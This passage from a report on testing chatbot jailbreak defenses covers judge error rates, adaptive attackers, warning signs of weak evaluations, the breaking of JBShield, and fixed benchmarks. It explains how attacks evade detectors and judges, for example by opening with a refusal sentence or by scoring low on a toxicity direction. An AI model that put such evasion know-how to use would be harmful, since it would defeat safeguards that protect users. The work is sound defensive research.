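In the tutoring test, where the judge reads up to 50 conversations for each goal, it would report about 40 broken goals out of 100 even if the monitor had stopped every attack. The claim allows five. An error rate of 1% may also be optimistic, since JADES, the best judge in Mu's comparison, wrongly reported success on 3.9% of the failures in the second set. (Those were hard cases, and plain refusals would be easier to judge.)

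Schwinn and colleagues studied such mistakes using 6,642 replies that a first judge had called harmful and people had then labeled. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, had scored 88% on Mu's first set, but here its accuracy on replies to unmodified requests was about 45% for one target model and 58% for another. This selection probably explains much of the drop, because the first judge had already removed most of the easy cases.

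A judge's false alarms can reverse a comparison between attacks. In one test by Schwinn and colleagues, an attack that sampled huge numbers of replies appeared to be the best, but it was the worst once they allowed for false alarms. Maple and colleagues also used the HarmBench classifier, so the 100% coverage in their study may include false alarms that accumulated over 36 settings.

Judges can also mistake harmful replies for harmless ones. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took harmful replies that judges had correctly identified and added harmless text around them. Three small language models used as judges changed their verdict on 57% to 100% of the replies. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict on only 3.4%, but an attack that used its gradients fooled it on 21 of 30. Two people checked 80 of the replies that had fooled a judge, and all 80 still contained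 the harmful content. One sentence of refusal at the start was often enough to fool the language models, and in two cases it also misled one of the people. A developer could therefore make a defense look better by training the chatbot to apologize before it answers, without making any answer safer.

#### Correcting the count

Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. This removes false alarms but ignores the successes that the judge missed. Allowing for both gives

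$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

where recall is the share of real successes that the judge finds. The difference is large for a judge like one of Gao's language models, which had a precision of 94% but a recall of only 17%. If it reported that 10% of replies were harmful, the true figure would be about 54%.

Precision also changes with the share of harmful replies in the data. Gao's figures imply that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless replies. Its precision was still 83.5% because nearly half of the replies in that collection were harmful. If only 2% of the replies in a test were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 11%, and a correction that used 83.5% would still count most of the false alarms as harmful replies. To use the formula, a tester has to measure precision and recall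 on a sample of replies from the test itself.

#### A separate final judge

Nguyen and colleagues also recommend using one judge to guide an attack and a different one to score the results, but they admit that in their own study, the same language model guided some of the attacks and scored the results.

Switching to a second language model as judge is of limited help because judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found goals on which their judges nearly all agreed and were wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining one usually did too, and in one case it was right only 17% of the time. The final decision should therefore come from a rule tied to a definite outcome or from a person.

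A model can still do most of the sorting. Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first, since the first may be a false alarm. In the tutoring test, a teacher could read the flagged conversations for each goal until finding one that contains a finished essay. The teacher should also read a random sample of the conversations the model labeled failures, to estimate how many successes it missed.

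### What the defense costs ordinary users

A defense can hinder ordinary users, as PIGuard did in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, and the attack success rate doesn't measure this. The developer of the tutoring chatbot has therefore promised to block no more than 1% of ordinary conversations.

The developer has to use the same settings for the attack test and the pupils' test. Most monitors produce a score and block anything above a threshold. If the developer used a strict threshold for the attack test and a lenient one for the pupils' test, it could report two excellent results that no real product would achieve together.

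Jain and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on the paragraph about contradictory text that they had added to the defenders' instructions. The paragraph cut attackers' wins across six scenarios from 110 of 270 battles to 70. The models gave helpful answers to 22 of 30 ordinary requests with the old instructions and to 23 of 30 with the new ones. There is no sign that the added paragraph made the models less helpful, but 30 requests are too few to rule that out. A result of 23 of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 59% to 88%.

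They also ran a competition in which teams built defenses around one small model. The median team's defense answered 99.1% of ordinary questions helpfully, and the more secure defenses were not noticeably less helpful. But teams submitted many versions, and the records don't show which version was used in each test, so the secure versions may not be the helpful ones. The 99.1% also allows up to three tries, with a new question after each failure. One team's defense passed 71% of the time on the first try and 90% with retries, so counting retries hides failures that users would notice.

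Checking that a monitor blocks no more than 1% of ordinary conversations takes a large sample. If the tutoring monitor blocked 3 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, the 95% interval would run from 0.1% to 0.9%, entirely below the limit. If it blocked 3 of 300, the interval would run from 0.3% to 2.9%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. The sample should include pupils who ask for comments on their own essays, because their conversations look most like the ones the monitor is supposed to stop.

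### The result of the tutoring test

The developer starts by replaying stored transcripts against the chatbot and its monitor. They achieve 2 of the 100 goals. To see what this implies for similar goals that nobody tested, the developer treats the 100 as a random sample and calculates a Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero. With $n$ goals, an observed rate $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

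$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 2 of 100, this gives 0.6% to 7.0%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, would give −0.7% to 4.7%. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end would have made the monitor appear to narrowly meet its 5% limit.

The developer then brings in two adaptive attackers and gives each 25 of the 50 conversations allowed per goal. Attacker A is a program that revises its messages after each reply, and attacker B is an experienced tester who has read the monitor's prompt. A teacher confirms every success.

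| Attack | Goals achieved | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transcripts | 2 of 100 | 0.6–7.0% |
| Attacker A | 20 of 100 | 13.3–28.9% |
| Attacker B | 15 of 100 | 9.3–23.3% |
| A or B | 30 of 100 | 21.9–39.6% |

Attackers A and B both achieved five of the same goals, so together they achieved 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. This disproves the claim that an attacker could achieve at most five. Either attacker's count would have been enough to disprove it, without the interval, because the claim was about these 100 goals. The interval shows that the monitor would almost certainly fail to meet the 5% limit on a new set of similar goals too.

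The developer calculated the interval for the stored transcripts correctly, but it is still far from 30% because it accounts for chance in the choice of goals and not for the weakness of the attack.

The small overlap also suggests that A and B missed many breakable goals. B broke only 5 of the 20 goals that A had broken, or a quarter. If B also found a quarter of all breakable goals, there would be about 60 of them. This rough guess assumes that the goals A broke were no easier or harder for B than the other breakable ones. If both attackers mostly found the easy goals, the real number is higher, and if they specialized in different kinds of goals, it is lower. Either way, the developer can't safely replace the failed claim with "at most 30", because a third attacker would probably break goals that A and B both missed.

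## Signs that a test was too weak

The developer of the tutoring chatbot only discovered that stored transcripts were a weak test because two better attackers came afterward. A reader of a published paper usually has only the developers' own results. Those results can still reveal a weak test if they include a comparison whose outcome should be impossible when the attacks work properly.

### Five warning signs from image research

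In their 2018 study of image defenses, Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs. Most of them follow from the fact that extra options for the attacker never lower the worst case, $S^*(D)$. If a more restricted attacker succeeds more often in a test, the tester has not found the best attack available to the less restricted one. The signs are:

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack could take the one step and stop, so it should never do worse. If it does, it has probably got stuck where no small change looks like an improvement.
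2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. An attacker with full access can ignore it. If access seems to hurt, the defense may be masking the gradient, which many black-box attacks don't use.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change succeed less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog.
4. Random search succeeds where the attack fails. Trying 100,000 random changes should not turn up an adversarial picture that a directed search missed.
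5. A larger limit does not help. Every change that the smaller limit allows is still available, and a much larger limit should raise the success rate considerably.

The original paper on thermometer encoding showed one of these signs. For the version with adversarial training, it reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on attack images made using another model, so the true worst-case accuracy was no better than 67%. The paper on stochastic activation pruning reported only a one-step attack, so readers could not compare the result with that of an iterative attack. The paper on adversarial training, a defense that held up, included all five checks.

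A defense can also mask its gradient by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a classifier for voting data on which raising the limit did not steadily improve a standard iterative attack. The models were often so confident that their outputs were exactly 1 and 0, and rounding errors spoiled the gradients. A modified loss function solved the problem.

A failed check shows that something is wrong with the attack. The defense may still turn out to be good once the tester has fixed the attack.

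### Versions for a conversation

The conversational versions in this table are a new proposal, based on the same reasoning, and not findings from the literature.

| Sign in image research | Proposed sign in a conversation |
|---|---|
| One step beats many | An attacker allowed one turn does better than the same attacker allowed 20 |
| Black-box beats white-box | An attacker who knows nothing about the monitor does better than the same attacker who has read its prompt |
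| Unlimited attacks fall short of 100% | The attacker misses many goals even with the monitor and the chatbot's restrictions switched off |
| Random search succeeds where the attack fails | Repeating the plain request achieves goals that the attacker missed with as many messages |
| A larger limit does not help | The success rate falls, or stays flat at a low level, when the attacker gets more conversations |

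Two of these signs appeared in the experiments described earlier. Cisco's multi-turn attacks did worse than its single prompts on Nova 2 Lite. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers facing a defender with memory won less often when they knew about the memory.

The check for unlimited attacks needed the most changes. Even an unlimited attacker may fail while the defense is on, because a chatbot that refused everything would withstand any message. If the attacker misses a goal with the defense off, the model can't do the task, the judge overlooked a success, or the attacker is faulty. In each case, that goal is a poor test of the monitor. A flat success rate is also more ambiguous than it is for pictures, because the defense may be working.

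The comparisons must use the same attacker, goals and judge. In the tutoring test, attacker B had read the monitor's prompt but achieved fewer goals than attacker A. But A was a program and B was a person, so they differed in more than their knowledge of the prompt. Chance could also explain the gap. Of the 25 goals that only one of them achieved, A achieved 15 and B achieved 10. Two equally good attackers would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. Giving A the prompt and running A again would be a better check.

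A faulty judge can also produce a false sign. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a rule-based judge measured success rates of 16.8% and 40.8% against two Llama models, but a judge that assessed the content of the replies measured 17.2% and 18.4%.

### Why passing all five checks is not enough

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their five signs might not cover every case of gradient masking, but developers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense did not mask its gradient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample, a defense that masks its gradient but shows none of the five signs.

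Their example is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside a classifier and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported that it passed all five checks. Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained a network with and without the noise. They attacked the noisy version with ordinary projected gradient descent, then with a version that averaged each gradient over 25 random draws. The table shows the remaining accuracy for one form of the defense.

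| Limit on the change | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

The noise appeared to add 5 to 10 points of accuracy, but under the averaged attack the noisy network did worse than the plain one. The same happened in all 16 configurations tested.

The five checks missed this because they mostly compare attacks with one another. Noise weakened both the one-step and the iterative attack, but the iterative attack still did better, as expected in a sound test. A conversational defense such as D-Judge, which misleads the judge inside an automated attacker, might pass for the same reason, since longer attacks could still beat shorter ones even if both stopped too early. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the checks, but warn that they may still miss some cases.

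### What to take from the 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide has a much longer checklist, which they warn is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defense could probably satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known at the time, did not. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in at least one defense evaluation that later proved wrong. Several of the items also make sense for conversations.

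One check is to double the number of steps an attack may take. If it then succeeds more often, the first search stopped too early. The tutoring claim limits the number of messages, so a tester would instead double something it doesn't limit, such as the computing used to prepare each message.

A tester can also check any new attack by trying it on a defense already known to be weak, or on one built with a deliberate flaw. Without this check, the tester may not notice that the attack works on nothing. If the defense makes random choices, the tester should first hold those choices constant. An attack that fails even then probably contains a mistake.

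Carlini and colleagues also ask for attacks that really differ from one another. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which ran 30 attacks on ten models, shows how much the choice of attacks matters. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the average was only 9% and half the attacks never worked, yet one succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who picked only attacks that failed would have concluded that either model was secure.

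When a weaker attack succeeds on some examples that a stronger one missed, Carlini and colleagues advise checking each one to find out why. Average success rates can hide these examples because the stronger attack may still succeed more often overall.

A reader can find many of these problems without running anything.

| Possible problem | What to check in the paper |
|---|---|
| Knowing the defense did not help the attacker | Find the ordinary version of each adaptive attack, often in another table, and compare the success rates |
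| The search stopped too early | Compare the average number of steps or messages with the maximum |
| Nobody finished tuning the attack | See whether the best setting was the highest or lowest one tried |
| The attacks were too similar | See in the appendix what each attack changes and what feedback it uses |
| Failed runs are missing from the rate | Recalculate it over all the goals |
| Others can't repeat the adaptive attack | Look for its own settings and code, not just those of the ordinary attacks |

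Two papers about a jailbreak defense called JBShield illustrate most of these problems.

### What JBShield's original results showed

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a defense that examines a model's activations at the end of a prompt. They used 30 harmless requests, 30 harmful ones and 30 jailbreaks to find two directions in the activations. The "toxic concept" separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak concept" separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests.

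JBShield scores each new prompt by how closely its activations line up with these directions. If $s_t$ and $s_j$ are the toxic and jailbreak scores, and $T_t$ and $T_j$ are their thresholds, it flags the prompt only when

$$s_t \ge T_t \quad \text{and} \quad s_j \ge T_j.$$

A second component then shifts the activations of a flagged prompt to strengthen the toxic concept and weaken the jailbreak concept, so that the model gives a safe answer. Zhang and colleagues reported that the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 2% across nine attacks and five models.

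The test was more serious than many. For five of the nine attacks, it used new prompts generated against the defended model instead of reusing old ones. It also included three attacks labeled adaptive, with 50 prompts per model and reported average success rates of 0.4%, 4.0% and 0.4%.

But the reported numbers gave reasons for doubt. In the main results, an ordinary gradient attack succeeded against JBShield 36% of the time on Mistral-7B and 18% on Vicuna-7B, while the adaptive version succeeded only 14% and 0% of the time. The captions name different components of JBShield, so the two tables may not be strictly comparable, but attackers who know a defense should not do worse than attackers who don't. The first average, 0.4%, is also wrong, because the five rates in the table average 3.6%.

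The appendix lists code for six of the ordinary attacks and reports that they ran with default settings, but it gives no settings for the adaptive ones. In the main detection test, Zhang and colleagues also gave JBShield 30 examples of each attack type before testing it on that type. When they calibrated it on one type and tested it on another, it mostly did well, but it did badly on one of the nine.

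### The re-evaluation

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked the defense on Llama 3 8B, where all three of the original adaptive attacks had failed every time. Their attacker had full access to the model and the defense, and could take up to 600 search steps for each of 100 harmful requests. They tried three aims in turn, and the table gives the best result for each against the detector.

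| Aim of the attack | Requests with a candidate prompt | Reported success rate | Successes out of all 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model from refusing | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| Evade the detector | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar calculated each rate only over requests where the search produced a candidate prompt. They conclude that an attacker needs both aims, but over all 100 requests, attacking the detector alone worked just as well.

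Either result alone shows that the original adaptive test was too weak. The combined attack also succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests against JBShield's second component. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind still left 38 to 59 successes. The main weakness was that the detector flagged a prompt only if its toxic and jailbreak scores were both high. The successful prompts had a high jailbreak score but a low toxic score, so the detector missed them.

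### How well did they test the rebuilt defense?

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how strongly the model's activations point toward refusal at three layers and five positions in the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how far these are from the typical pattern for harmless requests, $d_+$, and from the typical pattern for plain harmful requests, $d_-$, allowing for normal variation. It flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold $T$:

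$$\min(d_+, d_-) > T.$$

Plain harmful requests can pass because the model is supposed to refuse them itself. Derya and Sunar chose $T$ so that RTV would flag about 5% of ordinary prompts.

RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had saved from the attack on JBShield. That was a static test, so they also wrote two attacks against RTV, using full knowledge of how it worked. The better attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 514.5 steps on average, compared with 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. Derya and Sunar deserve credit for running the second test and publishing the failures, but some of the same warning signs apply to that test.

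The average search used most of its 600 steps, and the paper reports no run with a higher limit. It notes that successful attacks took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that extra steps might not help much, but doubling the limit would have tested this. Of the five values tried for one important setting of the attack, the lowest gave the best result, so an even lower value might have worked better.

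Older attacks designed without knowledge of RTV might work better against it than attacks designed to defeat it. RTV flagged only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an older program that rewrites requests in ordinary language without any access to the defense. In the original JBShield paper, PAIR succeeded 30% of the time against the same model with no defense. If getting past RTV and getting a harmful answer are unrelated, about 0.42 × 0.30, or 13%, of PAIR's prompts would do both. The same calculation gives 17% for AutoDAN, another older attack. These estimates are rough because they combine two experiments with 50 prompts each. Running the older attacks in full against RTV would show how often they actually succeed.

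Both papers tested only single prompts. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* adapts GradSafe, one of the detectors that JBShield's developers used for comparison, to work on dialogues. The adapted detector did well when the harmless conversations were synthetic but much worse when they were realistic, and thresholds chosen on the synthetic conversations did not work on the realistic ones. Successful attacks that escalated gradually remained hard to tell apart from ordinary chats.

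## What a credible evaluation must report, and who requires it

Readers can look for signs of a weak test only if the developer publishes enough detail, and developers mostly decide how much to publish. But in 2026, two organizations published common tests for comparing models. Governments have also issued a good deal of advice, and the EU has issued a binding rule.

### Two common tests with fixed attacks

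MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, measures how much known jailbreaks weaken a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They then disguised the same requests with known jailbreak techniques, sent them again, and compared the shares of safe replies:

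$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe share without attack} - \text{safe share under attack}.$$

Disguising requests raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. For the three smaller models, the increase averaged about 21 percentage points. Requests about violent crime drew unsafe replies 1.6% of the time when stated plainly and 16.7% of the time when disguised, so a model that almost always refuses a plain request may still answer a disguised one. Role-play and ready-made templates worked best, succeeding 35.7% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for encoding the request or changing its surface wording.

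The nonprofit FAR.AI tested closed models from four companies in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five domains, such as biological weapons and hacking. If it worked on at least half of the eight, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. They call an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

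| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model.

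FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard, under which neither these common attacks nor easily found variants should reliably get dangerous help from a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet this standard.

The two tests differ in most respects, but neither lets the attacker adapt.

| | MLCommons benchmark | AI Security Leaderboard |
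|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open-weight models | Closed models from four companies |
| Harmful requests | 264 in 11 categories | 360 in five domains |
| Attacks | Twelve techniques, eleven of them in the results | 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques |
| Length | One message | One message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups |
| May the attacker adapt? | No | No |
| Do wrongly refused harmless requests affect the score? | No | No |
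| Main result | Resilience gap and a grade | Number of universal jailbreaks and the cost of finding one |

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that revise themselves after seeing the target's responses, because running them at the scale of their study would cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can work where fixed ones stop making progress. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated method of this kind that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

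#### How the judges affect both results

Both organizations published their judges' error rates, which lets readers check the results. The MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones in a set that people had labeled. If $p$ is the true share of unsafe replies, a judge with those error rates would report

$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1-p).$$

At the error rates measured on the labeled set, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of replies even if all of them were safe, yet the benchmark reported 18.7%. The judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been much lower in the benchmark, perhaps because more of the replies there were plain refusals. The published error rates can't be used to correct the results, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise.

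FAR.AI's judges were more likely to miss successes. They overlooked 23.6% of the real ones and wrongly reported success on 2.3% of failures. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold:

$$0.764 \times 0.98 + 0.023 \times 0.02 \approx 0.75.$$

The judges probably miss fewer successes when an attack works well, so the real threshold may be lower. But an attack that worked on half the requests wouldn't count as universal even with a perfect judge. So the attacks may sometimes have worked on the two models with zeros in the table.

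### What a fixed benchmark is good for

A fixed test can expose bad defenses, as it did with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is also useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness and for comparing many models under the same conditions.

A good result is harder to interpret. Three models in the MLCommons test, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests. FAR.AI had reported in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) that attackers with little skill succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain it tested. The two tests used different requests and judges, which may account for some of the difference. But one of the successful attacks was a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor that still worked unchanged. An average over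 eleven techniques can look good even if a twelfth, left out of the test, works nearly every time.

Results for single messages may not hold for conversations either. In the Cisco tests described earlier, Conley and Chang found that the two results differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models.

Fixed tests also lose value as developers learn what is in them, so MLCommons keeps its attacks private. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models, keeps its test items private for the same reason. Even so, a developer can train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, including harmless messages. Maple and colleagues may test for this separately in future. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. One part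 of the index tests whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques.

### Binding rules and voluntary advice

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal requirement. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act does not specify how much the attackers must know about the defenses or how long they must try, so a company could argue that testing with stored attacks is enough.

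The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail, asking companies for safety measures that hold up under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the others must show this another way.

British guidance is voluntary. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers collect several kinds of evidence, including red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and that outsiders gather or assess it. It advises developers to write down why they think the evidence is sufficient, show this reasoning to outside reviewers and, ideally, publish a redacted version. It also recommends regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken a defense that was adequate at release. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which covers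 security from design to retirement, is also voluntary.

In the United States, NIST has come closest to asking for adaptive tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran experiments on prompt injection against agents and concluded that "Evaluations need to be adaptive", because red-teaming can expose weaknesses in a system that already handles the known attacks. This is a research finding, not a rule. In early 2025, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on a second draft of its voluntary advice to developers. NIST (2026) has since drafted a common vocabulary for attacks and countermeasures, with comments due by December 18. It covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST intends it to inform later standards. A shared vocabulary would make it easier to specify in a future rule which attacker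 a test must include.

So a company can follow most of this advice, and perhaps the EU's law, without testing its defense against an attacker who has studied it.

### What developers disclose

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. FAR.AI complains in its launch post that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with competitors' models.

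Even a success rate that can be compared across models should be reported with the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. Gray Swan tests 54 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks from its public competitions and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 of them could achieve up to about half of the goals against the first model and 95% against the second. If a system card gave only the one-attempt rate, readers would have to guess where the 50-attempt rate falls between that figure and the upper estimate.

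A reader of a system card can judge how strong a test was by checking whether the attackers knew how the safeguards worked, whether they could hold a conversation and start again after a refusal, and whether the test covered the model alone or the whole product with its filters. If the card omits these details, its success rate is best read as a result for stored attacks.

### Are adaptive tests practical?

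The most concrete objection to adaptive testing is its cost. Timm and colleagues consider an iterative search affordable for a handful of requests but not for thousands of attacks on hundreds of requests. However, their own method shows how to reduce the cost. Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million conversations for four models. The first stage used only 40 requests, or 240,000 conversations, and eliminated most of the weak attacks. A developer could likewise start an adaptive test with a few goals and expand it only if the first attacks fail. If the small test finds more successful attacks than the developer's claim allows, the developer can improve the defense before spending more on testing.

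Adaptive tests are also hard to reproduce, since two skilled attackers will try different things. Others can check a successful attack by resending the saved messages several times, but a failed search leaves no attack to replay. The developer therefore has to preserve the complete logs, the attacker's instructions and the settings, so that a reviewer can judge how hard the attacker tried. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) emphasizes reproducible findings and measurable outcomes even for red-teaming done by people.

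Fixed attacks are not fully reproducible either. Maple and colleagues explain that an attack's success rate in their benchmark may differ from the rate in the paper that introduced it, because the benchmark may define success differently or use different target models or settings.

A more serious problem is comparing defenses. If each one faces a different attack, a lower attack success rate could mean a better defense or a worse attacker. One solution is to keep the attackers and their budget the same and measure the effort they need. According to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, the AI Security Institute's red-teamers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for a later one. They eventually got past every system they tested, but the increase in time is useful evidence of progress. The time taken still depends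 on who the red-teamers are, and they may improve with practice, which would make the progress look smaller than it is.

A purchaser should use both kinds of test. A fixed benchmark can narrow a long list of models to a few, and an adaptive test of the complete product can then show whether any of them meets the purchaser's own requirements.

### Publishing results without helping attackers

A published jailbreak can help attackers immediately, and the model's developer cannot withdraw it. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix the copies people already use.

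If a developer publishes no evidence for a claim, readers have to trust the developer. MLCommons tries to solve this by publishing its methods, overall results and judge's error rates while withholding the attack prompts and code. It keeps the complete records for authorized auditors and researchers, and one member organization has reviewed the attack programs. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication and offers it to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers.

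MLCommons also withholds each model's results for individual kinds of harm. For the most sensitive kinds, it wants to publish results only with margins of error, which it can't yet calculate properly. A report that withholds a result should state whether the reason is that the number is unreliable or that publishing it would be dangerous.

A report can also indicate how serious a jailbreak is without revealing it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to rate jailbreaks by how much ability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The ratings would resemble the severity scores that security teams use for software flaws. With them, a company could report a narrow jailbreak and rate it as severe, whereas today it might report only that nobody found a universal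 one.

#### Access for outside testers

Controlled access also helps before publication, because outsiders can study a defense in detail while its developer fixes the flaws they find. The AI Security Institute reports that it found dozens of vulnerabilities in biological-security tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team, working with most of the leading companies, found a universal jailbreak for every model it tested, though newer models took much more effort.

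Giving testers access creates a risk, since anyone who steals a tester's credentials may learn how the safeguards work. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts on this problem for RUSI, a British security institute, with support from Google. According to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, the researchers found no common framework for granting or withdrawing access, and warned that even limited access can help someone prepare an attack.

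Readers also need to know who could have stopped publication of a bad result. The AI Security Institute works with companies by agreement, so a company that dislikes the terms can decline. If the company also chooses the testers, pays them and approves their report, the testing is less independent than "tested by outsiders" suggests.

### Guarantees by design

CaMeL, the defense described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, does not depend on a model recognizing an attack. One model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text and extracts facts from it, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each fact came from, and checks that source against security rules before every action.

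Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to an accountant whose address is in meeting notes. An attacker who has edited the notes can't make the agent forward the whole mailbox, because the program contains no such step, but can still replace the accountant's address with another. The software therefore needs a rule for addresses that come from documents other people can edit, such as asking the user to confirm them.

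This protection moderately reduces the number of tasks a system completes. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

The guarantee applies to the agent's actions, which leaves several gaps in a conversation. If the tutoring chatbot summarizes a web page that secretly promotes a paid course, CaMeL's rules could stop the chatbot from buying the course, but the summary might still recommend it. The pupil might then ask the chatbot to sign them up, and that request would come from a trusted user. CaMeL also doesn't stop the pupil who collects an essay piece by piece, because it is designed to carry out the user's wishes.

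Long conversations can expose the model that writes the programs to outside text. If that model can read earlier replies, and one of them quotes a web page, it receives text it was never supposed to see. A tester should look for such routes, for software mistakes and for harmful actions that the rules allow. The tester should also check whether users read confirmation requests or just approve them. These tests are narrower than tests of a filter, because the tester is looking for holes in definite rules, not for wording that might fool a model.

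TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises* reports that security agencies from five countries recommended a similar approach for agents in general in May 2026. They advised organizations to prioritize containment and the ability to reverse mistakes over efficiency until evaluation methods mature.

### A scale for judging a claim

The following scale is a new proposal, not an official standard. It grades the test, so a defense that fails at level 4 may still be better than one that passes at level 1. A report at any level should include the threat model, the exact version of the system, the goals, and the success rate of the same attacks without the defense. It should also give the judge's error rates on replies from the test and the share of ordinary conversations that the defense blocks at the same settings. Each level adds to the requirements of the levels below it.

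| Level | Description | What the report must add | What a low success rate supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested on stored attacks | Where the attacks came from, how old they are, and whether the developer trained the defense on similar ones | The defense stops people who copy these attacks |
| 2 | Tested on attacks that react to replies | Turns, conversations and attempts per goal, what the attacker could see, and the success rate as the budget grows | The defense stops general-purpose attackers with this budget |
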